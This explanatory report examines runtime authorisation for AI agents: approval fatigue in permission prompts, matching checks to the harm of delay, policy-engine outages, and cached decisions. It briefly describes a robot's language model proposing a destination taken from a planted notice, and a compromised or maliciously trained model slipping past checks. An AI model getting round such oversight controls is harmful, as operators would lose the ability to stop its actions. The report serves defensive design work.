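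Most prompts concern routine commands, which an attentive reviewer would also approve, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. When OpenAI had a separate AI agent review Codex's requests, the agent approved around 99% of them. Anthropic points out that its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully than others. However, people reject plans for many reasons besides safety, such as disliking the proposed design.

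Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many. But part of the decline might have occurred because testers who clicked through prompts without reading would have reached their fiftieth sooner.

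Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making automated checks the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command would have done them no harm, and developers may take more care with their own files. But the testers caught only about one in seven dangerous commands, so real developers could do several times better and still miss many.

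Data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Frequent prompts are therefore a poor trade-off, because each one stops the agent and seems to give less protection the more of them a person sees. A prompt that someone approves without reading may even do harm, because the log will record that a human authorised the action. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automated reviewer than with manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

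Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them good reviewers. Anthropic's testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to set in. What people are asked to judge may matter as much as how often they are asked. A manager who sees the customer's complaint, the order and any earlier refunds on one screen is more likely to spot a bad $400 payment than one who reaches it after approving 19 database lookups.

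## How much delay can different actions bear?

A customer can usually wait ten minutes while a manager approves a $400 refund, but a robot arm moving towards someone's hand can't wait that long for permission to stop. High-stakes actions don't always call for slow, careful checks, because "stakes" covers two kinds of harm. The system can cause harm by allowing an action it should have refused, or by allowing a proper action too late or refusing it by mistake.

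The harm of a wrongly allowed action depends on how large the action is, how far its effects spread and whether anyone can reverse it. A mistaken $400 refund is small and affects one order, and the retailer may get the money back. Raising the refund limit from $500 to $5,000 takes one call, but it increases the risk on every later refund. The harm of delay depends on how fast things get worse while the action waits. Each harm can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

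| Action | Harm if wrongly allowed | Harm if late or wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to a customer's file | Low: someone can delete it | Low: it can wait |
| Deleting a company's old backups | High: nobody may be able to restore them | Low: tomorrow will do |
| Stopping a robot arm | Low: usually a few seconds of lost work | High: the arm may injure someone |
| Switching a hospital's records to a standby database | High: recent entries may disappear | High: staff have no records until it happens |

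Only deleting the backups clearly suits a slow check. The note doesn't need one, and the robot's stop should have almost no check. The hospital's database is the hard case, because a careless switch could lose the prescriptions that doctors entered in the last minute, but the hospital has no records while the check runs.

A slower check delays every request but prevents harm only in the few cases that a faster check would have got wrong. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is improper even after it passes the fast rules, and a slower check would stop half of these, saving an average of 20 cents per refund processed. That probably justifies making the customer wait two more seconds. It doesn't cover 30 seconds of a reviewer's time, which costs 25 cents at $30 an hour.

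### Securities trading

Some American brokers used to let customers send orders to a stock exchange under the broker's own identifier with no check beforehand, a practice known as naked access. This made trading faster for customers, but the broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody noticed the fault for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

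At $6 million a second, an alarm that relies on a person to respond comes too late. The SEC concluded that controls applied only after the trade were inadequate. Its rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes, such as those priced far from the current quote. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on a customer's assurance that someone else is doing them.

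Setting the limits in advance makes the check fast. A broker can take days to decide how much credit to give a hedge fund, and when an order arrives, a computer only has to do a sum and compare it with the limit. But an engine that handles 1,000 orders a second, one at a time, still has only a millisecond for each. A single copy of Faramesh, which managed 130 actions a second in Fatmi's test, would immediately fall behind at that rate.

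Much of the harm of delay in trading comes from being slower than a competitor, so a rule that binds every broker reduces that harm. If only one broker had added checks, its fastest customers could have moved to a broker without them. The SEC expected uniform standards to reduce the opportunity for such moves.

The rule did not prevent the best-known failure of this kind. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after the rule took effect, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician updating the firm's order router failed to copy the new code to one of its servers, and no second technician checked the work. UNSW's summary of the case, *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, explains that a defect then left the router unable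 to detect when it had filled an order. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's safeguards had failed to prevent millions of erroneous orders, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule.

Many of those orders may have looked ordinary on their own. The problem was how many the router had already sent, which, like the retailer's daily cap on refunds, can be checked only against a running total. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists, among other controls, ones that "halt a system's operations in response to its own aberrant behavior". Such a control can monitor the total without sitting in the path of each order, so it need not delay any orders before it halts the system.

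### Electricity substations

When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the fault and sends a circuit breaker a message to open. If the breaker opens late, the fault can damage equipment and black out a wider area, but if it opens when there is no fault, customers lose power. Both harms are serious, yet IEC 61850, the international standard for communication inside substations, allows only about 3 milliseconds (ms) for the fastest of these messages to travel between devices.

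Few of the policy engines described so far would fit within this allowance. Faramesh's median decision time of 2.24 ms would alone use three-quarters of it, and Uchibeke's cloud service takes 53 ms, about 18 times the allowance.

Even verifying who sent the message can take too long. The companion security standard, IEC 62351, originally called for a digital signature on each message, which lets any receiver confirm the sender's identity. But computing a signature with the common RSA method could take a relay's small processor longer than the entire 3 ms. The 2020 edition instead uses message authentication codes, short tags computed from the message and a secret key that the sender and receivers share. These take a small fraction of the time but are weaker evidence of who sent the message, because any device that holds the shared key could forge a message from any other.

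Engineers decide which relays have authority to open which breakers when they configure the substation, long before a fault occurs. The breaker's controller ignores trip messages from anything else. During a fault, it only has to confirm that the message is genuine and current.

### Robots

A robot's movements take time, so an action that was safe when it began can become dangerous partway through. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues simulated a robot arm on a mobile base. A policy engine checked each action before it started, and a program called a watcher monitored the action as it ran. If someone walked into the workspace, the watcher was supposed to detect them and pause the arm.

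The check before each action took under a microsecond in 99 of 100 cases, well within the 1 to 10 ms between updates of a typical robot arm's control system. Qin and colleagues expect that passing messages between programs on a real robot would add 0.1 to 0.5 ms per call, which still fits within that interval. For reflexes that must work in less than a millisecond, such as avoiding a collision, they advise against an outside check and recommend building the limits into the motor controller or the hardware.

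The check before each action stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. A monitor that ran during actions caught 61.3% of the violations that arose after an action had started, while two rival designs that checked only beforehand caught none. The monitor did worst when a person came too close, detecting only 24.8% of those cases.

We can infer little about real robots from these miss rates, because Qin and colleagues chose the odds of detection themselves. They gave the watcher a sensitivity of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the simulated surroundings. These values average 0.60, so the detection rate of 61.3% mostly reflects their choice. The figure for people also follows from the simulation's design. The watcher was set to ignore human proximity in three of the four surroundings, which the simulation drew equally often, and that alone would limit detection to about a quarter.

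Raising the sensitivity to its maximum increased detection to 96.4%. Qin and colleagues warn that a more sensitive watcher would also raise more false alarms, but their test of different sensitivities doesn't count false alarms. The test therefore measures how sensitivity affects the harm of letting a dangerous movement continue, but not the harm of stopping a safe one.

A robot also needs a way to stop when it can't reach its policy engine. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) describe a system that refuses ordinary actions it cannot check, but authorises a small set of emergency actions in advance. The robot may stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each. Most of the actions that can't wait do little damage if the robot takes them by mistake.

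The conditions still matter, because an attacker could use false warnings to stop a hospital robot and delay someone's medicine. Chepuri and Srivastava did not test the emergency set, but in one of their trials they left a condition out of a policy by mistake. They had meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low. Without that condition, the system allowed the robot's language model to send it back to base. Once they added the condition, the system refused the same action.

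### Checking without a last-minute wait

The trading limits, the breaker settings and the emergency actions all rely on authorising a bounded range of actions beforehand. AuthGuard-R extends this to a robot's whole job. In one example, a hospital worker signs a mission that lets a particular robot carry one package of medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The language model may propose the new destination, but the system refuses it because the mission doesn't include it.

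The saving comes from verifying the signature once and storing the result, after which each action needs only a quick comparison with the mission. For a mission of ℓ actions, the cost of each is:

cost per action = signature check ÷ ℓ + comparison with the mission + record

If the signature took 2 ms to verify and the mission had 20 actions, verification would add an average of 0.1 ms per action. Chepuri and Srivastava give the formula but no timings. AuthGuard-R still checks at every step that the mission has not expired or been revoked. In 240 attacks on two language models, the models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and AuthGuard-R refused all of them. In a separate test it accepted all seven legitimate actions, a small sample for judging how often it would obstruct real work.

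It is difficult to decide what range of actions one approval should cover. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) designed a system for agents that manage databases and similar infrastructure. They point out that a small change to an action can call for different evidence. For example, proof that one standby database is up to date does not show that another is. Their design allows approvals that cover a range of actions, but in their prototype each approval covers one exact action, and any change to that action requires a new check.

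The amount of money at risk is easier to limit. The retailer could let each agent refund up to $2,000 before it has to query the engine again, which means one query for every five $400 refunds. If the retailer then suspended an agent and the suspension didn't reach it, the agent could pay out at most what remained of its $2,000. A time limit alone, such as the one-hour limit on the cached decision, doesn't cap the amount.

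Another technique is to run the check while the agent prepares the action and hold back only the final effect. If drafting a $400 refund takes three seconds and a model's check takes two, the customer waits three seconds instead of five. The payment system could reserve the money in the meantime and send it once the engine approves. This works only if the preparation does no harm when the engine rejects the action.

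The engine must also have checked the same action that takes effect. If the agent raises the amount to $450 after the check begins, the approval should no longer count. To enforce this, He and Yu include in each approval a digest, a short code computed from the exact action, and reject any action whose digest differs.

Conditions can also change between approval and effect. Peng and Wu's MasuGate closes this gap for shared budgets. He and Yu's gateway re-reads the important conditions just before it forwards an action, but a standby database could still fail after that check. Only a test in the same step as the change would catch that failure. He and Yu relate this to commit-time authorisation, which requires permission to be valid at the moment a lasting effect occurs.

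A company can save still more time by running slow checks only on the steps that nobody can undo. Most of the 20 tool calls behind a refund just read records. If a two-second model check covered only the payment and fixed rules covered the rest, the checks would add a little over two seconds to the job instead of 40.

This depends on sorting the steps correctly. He and Yu warn that reading is not automatically low-risk, because it can disclose information. Once an agent has emailed a salary record to a stranger, no one can take it back, so the email needs the careful check even though it changes nothing in the company's systems. Physical actions can also be hard to reverse. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded 53% of the time. Some attempts failed because the robot's actions could not be reversed.

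Companies can sometimes change which steps are irreversible. If a storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, an agent's deletions can go through on a fast check, since someone can restore the files. Permanently erasing the files then becomes the step that should wait.

### Matching scrutiny to risk

These techniques need a way to decide which actions get the careful check. AuthGuard-R uses tiers based on a risk score, which takes into account the action, the place, the object, the force involved and the effect on privacy. The score determines how many people must approve. Moving along a public corridor needs one operator's approval, entering a restricted area also needs a supervisor's, and disabling a safety device may need approval from several members of a designated group. The language model can't lower an action's score by describing it differently, whoever sets the tiers.

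He and Yu use six ratings instead of one score:

- how severe the consequences could be
- how many systems they could reach
- how hard they would be to reverse
- how uncertain the available observations are
- how much else depends on the system
- how plausible a bad outcome is

Actions with higher ratings require more evidence. For example, before an agent switches a database to its standby copy, a policy might require both a fresh reading showing that the copy is complete and separate proof that the old database has stopped accepting changes. The system requests any missing evidence and denies the action if the evidence shows that a requirement is not met.

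With separate ratings, one action can be riskier than another in some respects and safer in others, with no overall ranking. Separate ratings also prevent strong evidence on one point from making up for missing evidence on another. For example, a hundred recent readings of the standby copy would not show that the old database had stopped.

He and Yu compared seven versions of the check on 13 invented scenarios, in 2,730 local trials. In its 390 trials, the full system completed 120 harmless database switches and no harmful ones, while a check of permission alone let through 180 harmful switches. A simpler check that re-read live conditions just before acting achieved most of that improvement. It also completed 120 harmless switches and let through 30 harmful ones, all in a scenario where three apparently separate sources shared one fault. He and Yu built the scenarios around their own system's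 features, so the counts don't predict how often it would prevent harm in practice.

The trials also did not test whether the six ratings are right. He and Yu describe the ratings as policy categories, "not calibrated probabilities", so nobody has compared them with how often things actually go wrong. Every scenario involved a database switch, so the trials could not show whether the ratings would give a riskier action more scrutiny than a safer one. The check itself took a median of roughly 5 to 27 ms, depending on the number of requirements and excluding the time needed to gather the evidence.

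A policy published in November 2026 rates the agent rather than the action. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, combine three measures, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each readiness score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. Agents are meant to gain authority more slowly than they lose it, so an agent rises one level only after three consecutive readings comfortably above the top of its current level. If its score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings, it drops at once to the level that matches the new score.

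In simulation, this worked well when an agent's condition declined suddenly. Shihab and colleagues generated 100 artificial histories in which an agent's condition was poor for 20 intervals. With a sudden decline, the agent held more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of those intervals, compared with 9.8 under a policy that needed three readings to change authority in either direction.

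The rule fails when readiness declines gradually. Suppose an agent's readiness falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in ten steps of 0.03. Its score now corresponds to level 1, but the agent stays at level 3 because no single step exceeded 0.10. When the simulated decline took ten intervals, the policy did not withdraw authority in any of the 100 histories. Agents held too much authority for 18.2 of the 20 intervals, compared with 10.3 under the comparison policy and 17.9 under one that never changed an agent's level. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on how low the score has fallen, but have not tested it.

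The readiness score is no better calibrated than He and Yu's ratings. Shihab and colleagues set the weights and thresholds as design choices, tested them on random numbers rather than a working agent, and attached no permissions to the levels. Because the score is a weighted sum, a good result on one factor can also offset a bad result on another, which He and Yu's separate requirements prevent. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the maximum risk would score 0.6, enough for level 3.

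Withdrawing authority quickly makes sense when a wrongly allowed action is worse than a delayed one, but none of these methods estimates the harm of delay. All six of He and Yu's ratings concern what could go wrong if an action proceeds, and so does AuthGuard-R's risk score. Switching a hospital to its standby database would rate highly on severity, reach and difficulty of reversal, so it would require the most evidence while the staff waited. In 30 of He and Yu's trials, the evidence was unavailable although the standby database was healthy, and their system refused the switch every time. A hospital could rate the harm of waiting separately and use that rating to decide which evidence to collect continuously, so that proof of a healthy standby is already available when the main database fails.

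## What happens when the central policy engine fails?

Suppose the retailer's payment service works 99.95% of the time, and the policy engine it must query before each refund works 99.9% of the time. If the service refuses refunds whenever it can't get a decision, customers can get their money only while both are working. When the two fail independently of each other, their availabilities multiply:

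0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9985

In a 30-day month, refunds would be unavailable for about 65 minutes instead of 22. If the retailer allowed refunds without a decision from the policy engine, it would avoid the extra 43 minutes of downtime, but about 86 refunds worth roughly $35,000 would be issued unchecked.

The same multiplication applies to the engine's own dependencies. If an engine that would otherwise be available 99.9% of the time needs a database and a store of encryption keys, each also available 99.9% of the time, its availability drops to about 99.7%, or about 130 minutes of downtime a month.

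The usual remedy is a second copy. Two copies that fail independently are both down one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), provided that traffic switches between them instantly and either can handle all of it. But some faults are common-cause failures, which disable several supposedly independent copies at once. If a share *c* of each copy's downtime comes from such faults, the fraction of time when both copies are down is:

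*c* × 0.001 + ((1 − *c*) × 0.001)²

| Arrangement | Engine downtime in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| One copy | 43 minutes |
| Two fully independent copies | 2.6 seconds |
| Two copies, 10% common-cause | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| Three copies, 10% common-cause | 4 minutes 19 seconds |

The 10% is an illustration, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. Extra copies shrink the second term but not the first, so a third copy saves about two seconds a month.

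Copies of a policy engine can fail from the same cause even if they share no equipment. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a fault in Azure Resource Manager, the gateway through which customers manage their cloud services. The gateway authorises each operation using policies stored in a database. On 8 December 2025, an automated system replaced the database key without warning, and the gateway could no longer read the policies. Management operations failed for about three hours across all regions of Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for the US government. Microsoft's separate cloud in China had suffered a similar fault about three hours earlier. The two clouds had separate keys and replacement timers, but Microsoft had created both keys on the same day in February 2025 and mistakenly left automatic replacement on for both.

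### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

The best-documented failure of a central checking service happened at Google and began with one faulty policy entry. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. Service Control is the core program in the system that checks whether each request to Google's programming interfaces (APIs) is authorised and within the customer's usage limit (quota). Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own policy database, but Google replicates the policy data to every region almost instantly so that quotas apply worldwide.

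On 29 May, Google released new code for additional quota checks, one region at a time. The release appeared to go well because the new code would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. The code could not handle missing data. It also lacked a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time, but it did have an emergency off switch, which Google calls a "red-button".

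At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed when it tried to use a missing value, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They finished applying the off switch 40 minutes after the outage began, and smaller regions started to recover first. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all queried the policy database at once and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, lengthening intervals between attempts. The engineers had to limit restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. An outage of that length uses up nearly four months of the downtime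 that 99.9% availability allows.

The failure spread to companies that build on Google's services. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare among those affected, and GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours 56 minutes of disruption to its software development platform. According to BTW Media, resources already running on Google Cloud largely kept serving users, but the tools for inspecting, scaling or recovering them were widely impaired. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so it could not warn them.

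The faulty check concerned quotas, not permission to act. However, the network monitoring company ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as a denial of permission, because its tests of Spotify returned "unauthorized" errors throughout (*Google Cloud Outage Analysis*, 2025). Google's report describes only crashes. Outside measurements can show which errors customers received, but they are weaker evidence of what happened inside Google's systems than the logs Google had.

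Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open. That is reasonable for quota checks, since a customer who briefly exceeds a quota usually does little damage. But a permission check that fails open could let a stranger delete a customer's database. The outage therefore supports separating the two kinds of check more than it supports letting both fail open. Google had earlier evidence for separating them. SecurityWeek's *Disaster Recovery* reports that a bug in an automated quota system disrupted Google's global authentication, and with it Gmail and YouTube, for 47 minutes in December 2020.

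### One component that every call needs

Some systems are designed to stop all actions when the policy engine fails. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system whose kernel, its most privileged part, checks every tool call in six layers. Five are quick tests, such as whether this agent may use this tool, and together with the log entry they take 11.3 microseconds. The other layer asks a language model whether the call looks dangerous, which takes about 358 ms. If the model has not loaded, runs out of working memory or gets stuck, the kernel denies every tool call on the machine until the model recovers. An agent could not even read a harmless file, because the quick tests cannot approve a call on their own.

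Son has a good reason for this strictness. In a test of 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous, the full system let 7 dangerous calls through, compared with 27 without the model. Using only the quick tests would have kept the agents working but lost most of the protection.

The model can also delay calls while it is working normally. It checks one call at a time, which limits the whole machine to about 2.8 calls a second. The retailer's 40 checks a minute would fit within that limit, but five teams of that size would exceed it. The queue has no priorities, so an urgent call from a trusted system agent waits behind any calls a busy, less trusted agent has already sent.

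Governed MCP is one researcher's prototype, but commercial services also depend on shared checks. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that supports all its Gemini models. Google's report, reposted in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), describes 1 hour 58 minutes of increased errors for customers using the models through its Vertex AI service.

### Releasing policies in stages

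An engine can keep answering promptly when a policy is wrong, so a monitor that measures only speed and availability won't detect the fault. The same can happen when the facts a policy relies on are wrong. In 2020, according to the trade publication ARN, a bulk update of group memberships at Google led its permissions system to serve out-of-date information.

Engineers usually limit the harm from faulty code by releasing it to a small group first. Google did this with the new quota code but sent the policy data everywhere at once. It has since promised to release such data gradually too, with time to detect problems. If the blank fields had reached one region first, the crashes would probably have been limited to that region.

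Releasing policy changes gradually also delays the withdrawal of permissions. Suppose the retailer divides its refund agents into four equal groups and sends every change to one group at a time, half an hour apart. If it then suspended all the agents, the last group would stop 90 minutes after the first, and the agents would issue 90 more refunds, worth $36,000, in the meantime. It is better to send suspensions to all agents immediately and release new rules in stages. A suspension can have a fixed format that engineers test in advance, and it can only remove permissions, though a mistaken one can still stop legitimate work.

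An outage at Microsoft in February 2026 exposed a weakness in staged release. According to Microsoft, an automated job was applying a policy that turned off anonymous access to storage accounts. Because of a data error, it also changed accounts that were meant to stay open, including ones holding files that virtual machines need during setup. The rollout began region by region, but a defect in the health assessment let the error spread quickly across many regions. Customers there could not reliably create or expand virtual machines. Engineers stopped the job 3 hours 15 minutes after the trouble began, whereas Google had found the cause of its crash within ten minutes. An unwanted refusal is plausibly harder to trace than a crash, because the policy is meant to refuse access, but two incidents are too few to establish a rule.

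Staged release can also miss a fault because the early groups are too lightly loaded to reveal it. In December 2025, Microsoft changed the database settings of Privileged Identity Management, a service that staff use to temporarily activate powerful roles. The change passed through several groups of customers without an error. It reached a busier group late on a Friday, and failures began on Monday morning. Each request now took more processing, which eventually used up the available database connections. For about ten hours, some customers had trouble activating roles. Microsoft reports that its engineers reversed the change before they had linked it to the failures.

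### Going back to the last good policy

An engine can also keep the last policy that worked and return to it when a new one fails to load. This could have helped Google if each copy of Service Control had rejected the blank fields before trying to use them. It would not have helped with Microsoft's storage policy, which loaded correctly and then blocked the wrong accounts.

Azure's network gateways, which connect customers' own networks to Microsoft's cloud, used this kind of fallback on 30 September 2026. They depend on instructions from a central service, although they are not policy engines. Many gateways restarted for updates within a short period and overloaded that service. A health check then marked restarted gateways as ready before they had their instructions, so the update moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, the gateways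 loaded their last working configuration and reconnected, according to Microsoft.

The fallback worked, but only after a long wait. Switching sooner would have shortened the outage but increased the chance of running on old instructions during a brief fault. In a policy engine, old instructions may include permissions since withdrawn. If the retailer's engine went back to a policy from before a suspension, the suspended agents could pay refunds again.

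Okta, which provides login and access control for other companies, put one part of its service into read-only mode during a fault on 26 December 2025, according to its own account, reposted in Pingoru's *Okta incident* (2025). For about two hours, customers on that part of the service could still log in and open their applications, but they could not create or modify users or settings. A customer who discovered a stolen account during that time would have had to block it some other way.

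### Overload and retries

Microsoft's storage outage led to another failure as engineers repaired it. When they restored access to the files, many blocked jobs resumed at once and overloaded the service that manages identities for software on Azure. Programs that received an error automatically retried, which added to the load. Azure's routing then redirected the retries from the East US region to West US, and the service failed there too. Engineers added capacity twice, but the backlog of retries overwhelmed it both times. The service recovered only after they removed all its traffic and gradually let requests back in. The identity failures lasted about six hours.

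Retrying makes sense when a fault is brief, but it can keep an overloaded engine from recovering. Suppose 1,000 enforcement points query an engine at once, and the engine handles 130 requests a second, as one copy of Faramesh did in Fatmi's test. It could answer them all in 7.7 seconds. But suppose each enforcement point times out after two seconds and resends its query, up to three times. Only the first 260 get an answer in time. If the engine works through its queue in order and can't detect which queries have timed out, it spends the next 5.7 seconds on 740 expired queries. By then the first repeats have expired too. The engine evaluates 3,220 queries over 25 seconds, and 740 of the 1,000 enforcement points never get a usable answer.

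A slow engine causes trouble even without retries, because each unanswered request takes up a connection and some memory:

open requests = arrival rate × average delay

At 130 requests a second and a delay of 53 ms, about seven requests are open at any moment. If the delay rises to five seconds, 650 are open, and the engine may run out of connections before it runs out of processing power.

A service that supplies account information for requests to AI models failed in Azure's Sweden Central region on 29 September 2026. A software update had cleared stored data elsewhere, which sent about 20 times the normal traffic to the service. Replies slowed, connections stayed open longer, and soon the service could not open new ones. Each copy of the service had a health check that required a connection to the database, so copies that couldn't connect restarted automatically, although the database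 was healthy. The restarts left fewer copies to handle the load. Adding copies and computing power did not end the outage. Microsoft eventually removed the database requirement from the health check, and the service recovered within 20 minutes.

The standard remedies are to limit the number of retries, lengthen the wait after each one, and add a random amount to each wait so that callers don't all retry at once. An overloaded engine can also reject new requests before they join a queue it cannot clear. These measures help only if the limits apply to the resource that runs out. In the Privileged Identity Management outage, Microsoft limited the number of requests. That number stayed normal while each request required more resources, so the limits never took effect. A retry limit also may not be enough for AI agents, because an agent that receives an error may try a different tool instead of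 repeating the original call.

### Dividing the engine into cells

A company can also divide its engine into cells, each a separate copy that serves only some of the customers or agents. This makes it less likely that everyone loses service at once, and it lets engineers compare a failing cell with healthy ones. However, it does not reduce the average customer's downtime. If each of 20 cells is down for 43 minutes a month, every customer still loses 43 minutes.

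Okta's incident record gives some idea of how well cells contain faults. Okta's *System Status* (2026) lists 27 incidents that began between January and October 2026. Okta labels 11 of them "Third Party", and 9 of those affected more than one cell. It attributes the other 16 to its core service, and 12 of those stayed within one cell. The cells seem to have contained most of Okta's own faults but few of those from outside suppliers. Many of the widespread incidents were minor for most customers, such as delayed text messages. The list includes only the incidents Okta chose to publish.

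In a more serious example on 24 July, a third-party fault caused timeouts and failed logins in four cells for up to half an hour. Auth0, another identity service that Okta owns, reported a disruption in the same hour in *Regional Service Disruption on Public Cloud Environments* (2026). The notice gives no cause, but a shared supplier would explain the timing.

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, also uses cells. According to Virtualization Review (2026), it has spare capacity to prevent a failure in part of a cell from overloading the rest, and backup suppliers for services such as internet addressing. Entra ID still had an outage of several hours on 29 October 2025 because of a fault in Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic to Microsoft's services.

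Cells also make shared limits harder to enforce. If the retailer split its 20 refund agents between two cells, each cell would need its own quota within the $400,000 daily cap, or both would have to use a single ledger. If that ledger failed, refunds would stop in both cells.

### An engine that approves what it should refuse

An attacker who controls the policy engine doesn't need to bypass any enforcement point, because the engine approves the attacker's requests and the enforcement points let them through as designed. Setting enforcement points to refuse actions when no decision arrives doesn't help, because the compromised engine still sends decisions. A second copy of the engine doesn't help either if it reads the same altered policy. The attack may also go unnoticed for longer than an outage, since customers complain about failed refunds but seldom report refunds they weren't owed.

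Son put the check inside the kernel so that agents could not disable it, but this makes a flaw in the kernel more damaging. Son acknowledges that an attack on the kernel would compromise the gateway directly, and that a maliciously trained model would defeat the safety check, but excludes both from the threats that Governed MCP is meant to handle.

Some protection has to come from outside the engine. The retailer's payment system could enforce its own limits whatever the engine approves, refusing any refund larger than the original purchase and capping total refunds at $400,000 a day. A compromised engine could still lose the retailer up to $400,000 a day, but it could not empty the account at once. Requiring two people to sign each policy change would stop an attacker who had stolen one administrator's password, but not one who had replaced the engine's software.

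The retailer could also recheck a sample of past requests on a separate machine with its own copy of the approved policy. If the rules are deterministic and the log includes the facts behind each decision, any difference between the original and rechecked decisions points to a fault or tampering. This finds bad approvals only after the money has gone. The enforcement points must also send their records somewhere the engine cannot alter them, because an attacker who controls both the decisions and the log can make the two agree.

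## Can decisions move closer to the action?

To decide on refunds without querying the central engine, the retailer's payment system would have to rely on something it had received earlier, such as a copy of the rules, a previous answer, a signed permission or a replicated database. Any of these can be out of date when the agent acts.

### A policy engine beside each application

A company can write its rules centrally and evaluate them locally. A central server packs the rules, with any data they need, into a compressed file called a bundle. A copy of the policy engine runs beside each application and regularly downloads the latest bundle. When an agent proposes an action, the enforcement point queries the local copy, which usually returns a decision within a few milliseconds.

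In the sample configuration in Open Policy Agent's documentation, the engine waits 10 to 20 seconds between downloads of bundles of rules. It verifies a signature on each bundle, so that nobody can substitute altered rules, and saves the latest bundle to disk. Styra's documentation for a commercial version of the engine also lists long polling, in which the server holds a download request open until it has new rules to send.

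If the bundle server fails, the local engines continue with the rules they have, and an engine that restarts can load them from disk. Engineers at the online fashion retailer Zalando, quoted by sysdesign-wiki, say their central policy system publishes bundles to Amazon's S3 file storage, and the local engines download them from there. If the policy system fails, Zalando can't issue new rules, but it can still start new engines as traffic grows.

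Both the rules and the data in a bundle can go out of date. Rules change rarely, so a delay of 20 seconds seldom matters. A list of suspended agents fits easily in a bundle, but an up-to-date history of every order probably doesn't, so the local engine has to get those facts from the application or decide without them. The 20-second limit holds only while downloads succeed. An engine that loses its connection at nine will still apply the nine o'clock rules at noon, unless the company has set a maximum age for bundles.

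Delays at different stages add up. Suppose the retailer builds a new bundle every five minutes, the local engines download it within 20 seconds, and the enforcement points reuse each answer for a minute. A suspension could then take 6 minutes 20 seconds to reach every agent, long enough for about a dozen refunds worth roughly $5,000.

### Reusing an earlier answer

With cached decisions, the rules stay at the centre, and the enforcement point stores only the engine's earlier answers. If the engine fails, actions with a stored answer can continue until that answer expires, but a new kind of request gets no decision. A stored answer can also be out of date, because the rules, the permission or the facts of the case may have changed since the engine gave it.

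The cost of this staleness is easy to calculate. Suppose agents act λ times a minute on a decision that the enforcement point renews every T minutes. If the retailer withdraws the permission u minutes after a renewal, the agents can continue for the remaining T − u minutes:

actions after revocation = λ × (T − u)

The worst case is a revocation immediately after a renewal, when u is zero and the agents can act λT times. If the revocation is equally likely at any moment in the period, u averages T/2, and so the agents act λT/2 times on average. At two $400 refunds a minute, this gives:

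| Decision reused for | Refund queries per hour | Most refunds after a suspension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 2 ($800) | 1 ($400) |
| 15 minutes | 4 | 30 ($12,000) | 15 ($6,000) |
| 1 hour | 1 | 120 ($48,000) | 60 ($24,000) |

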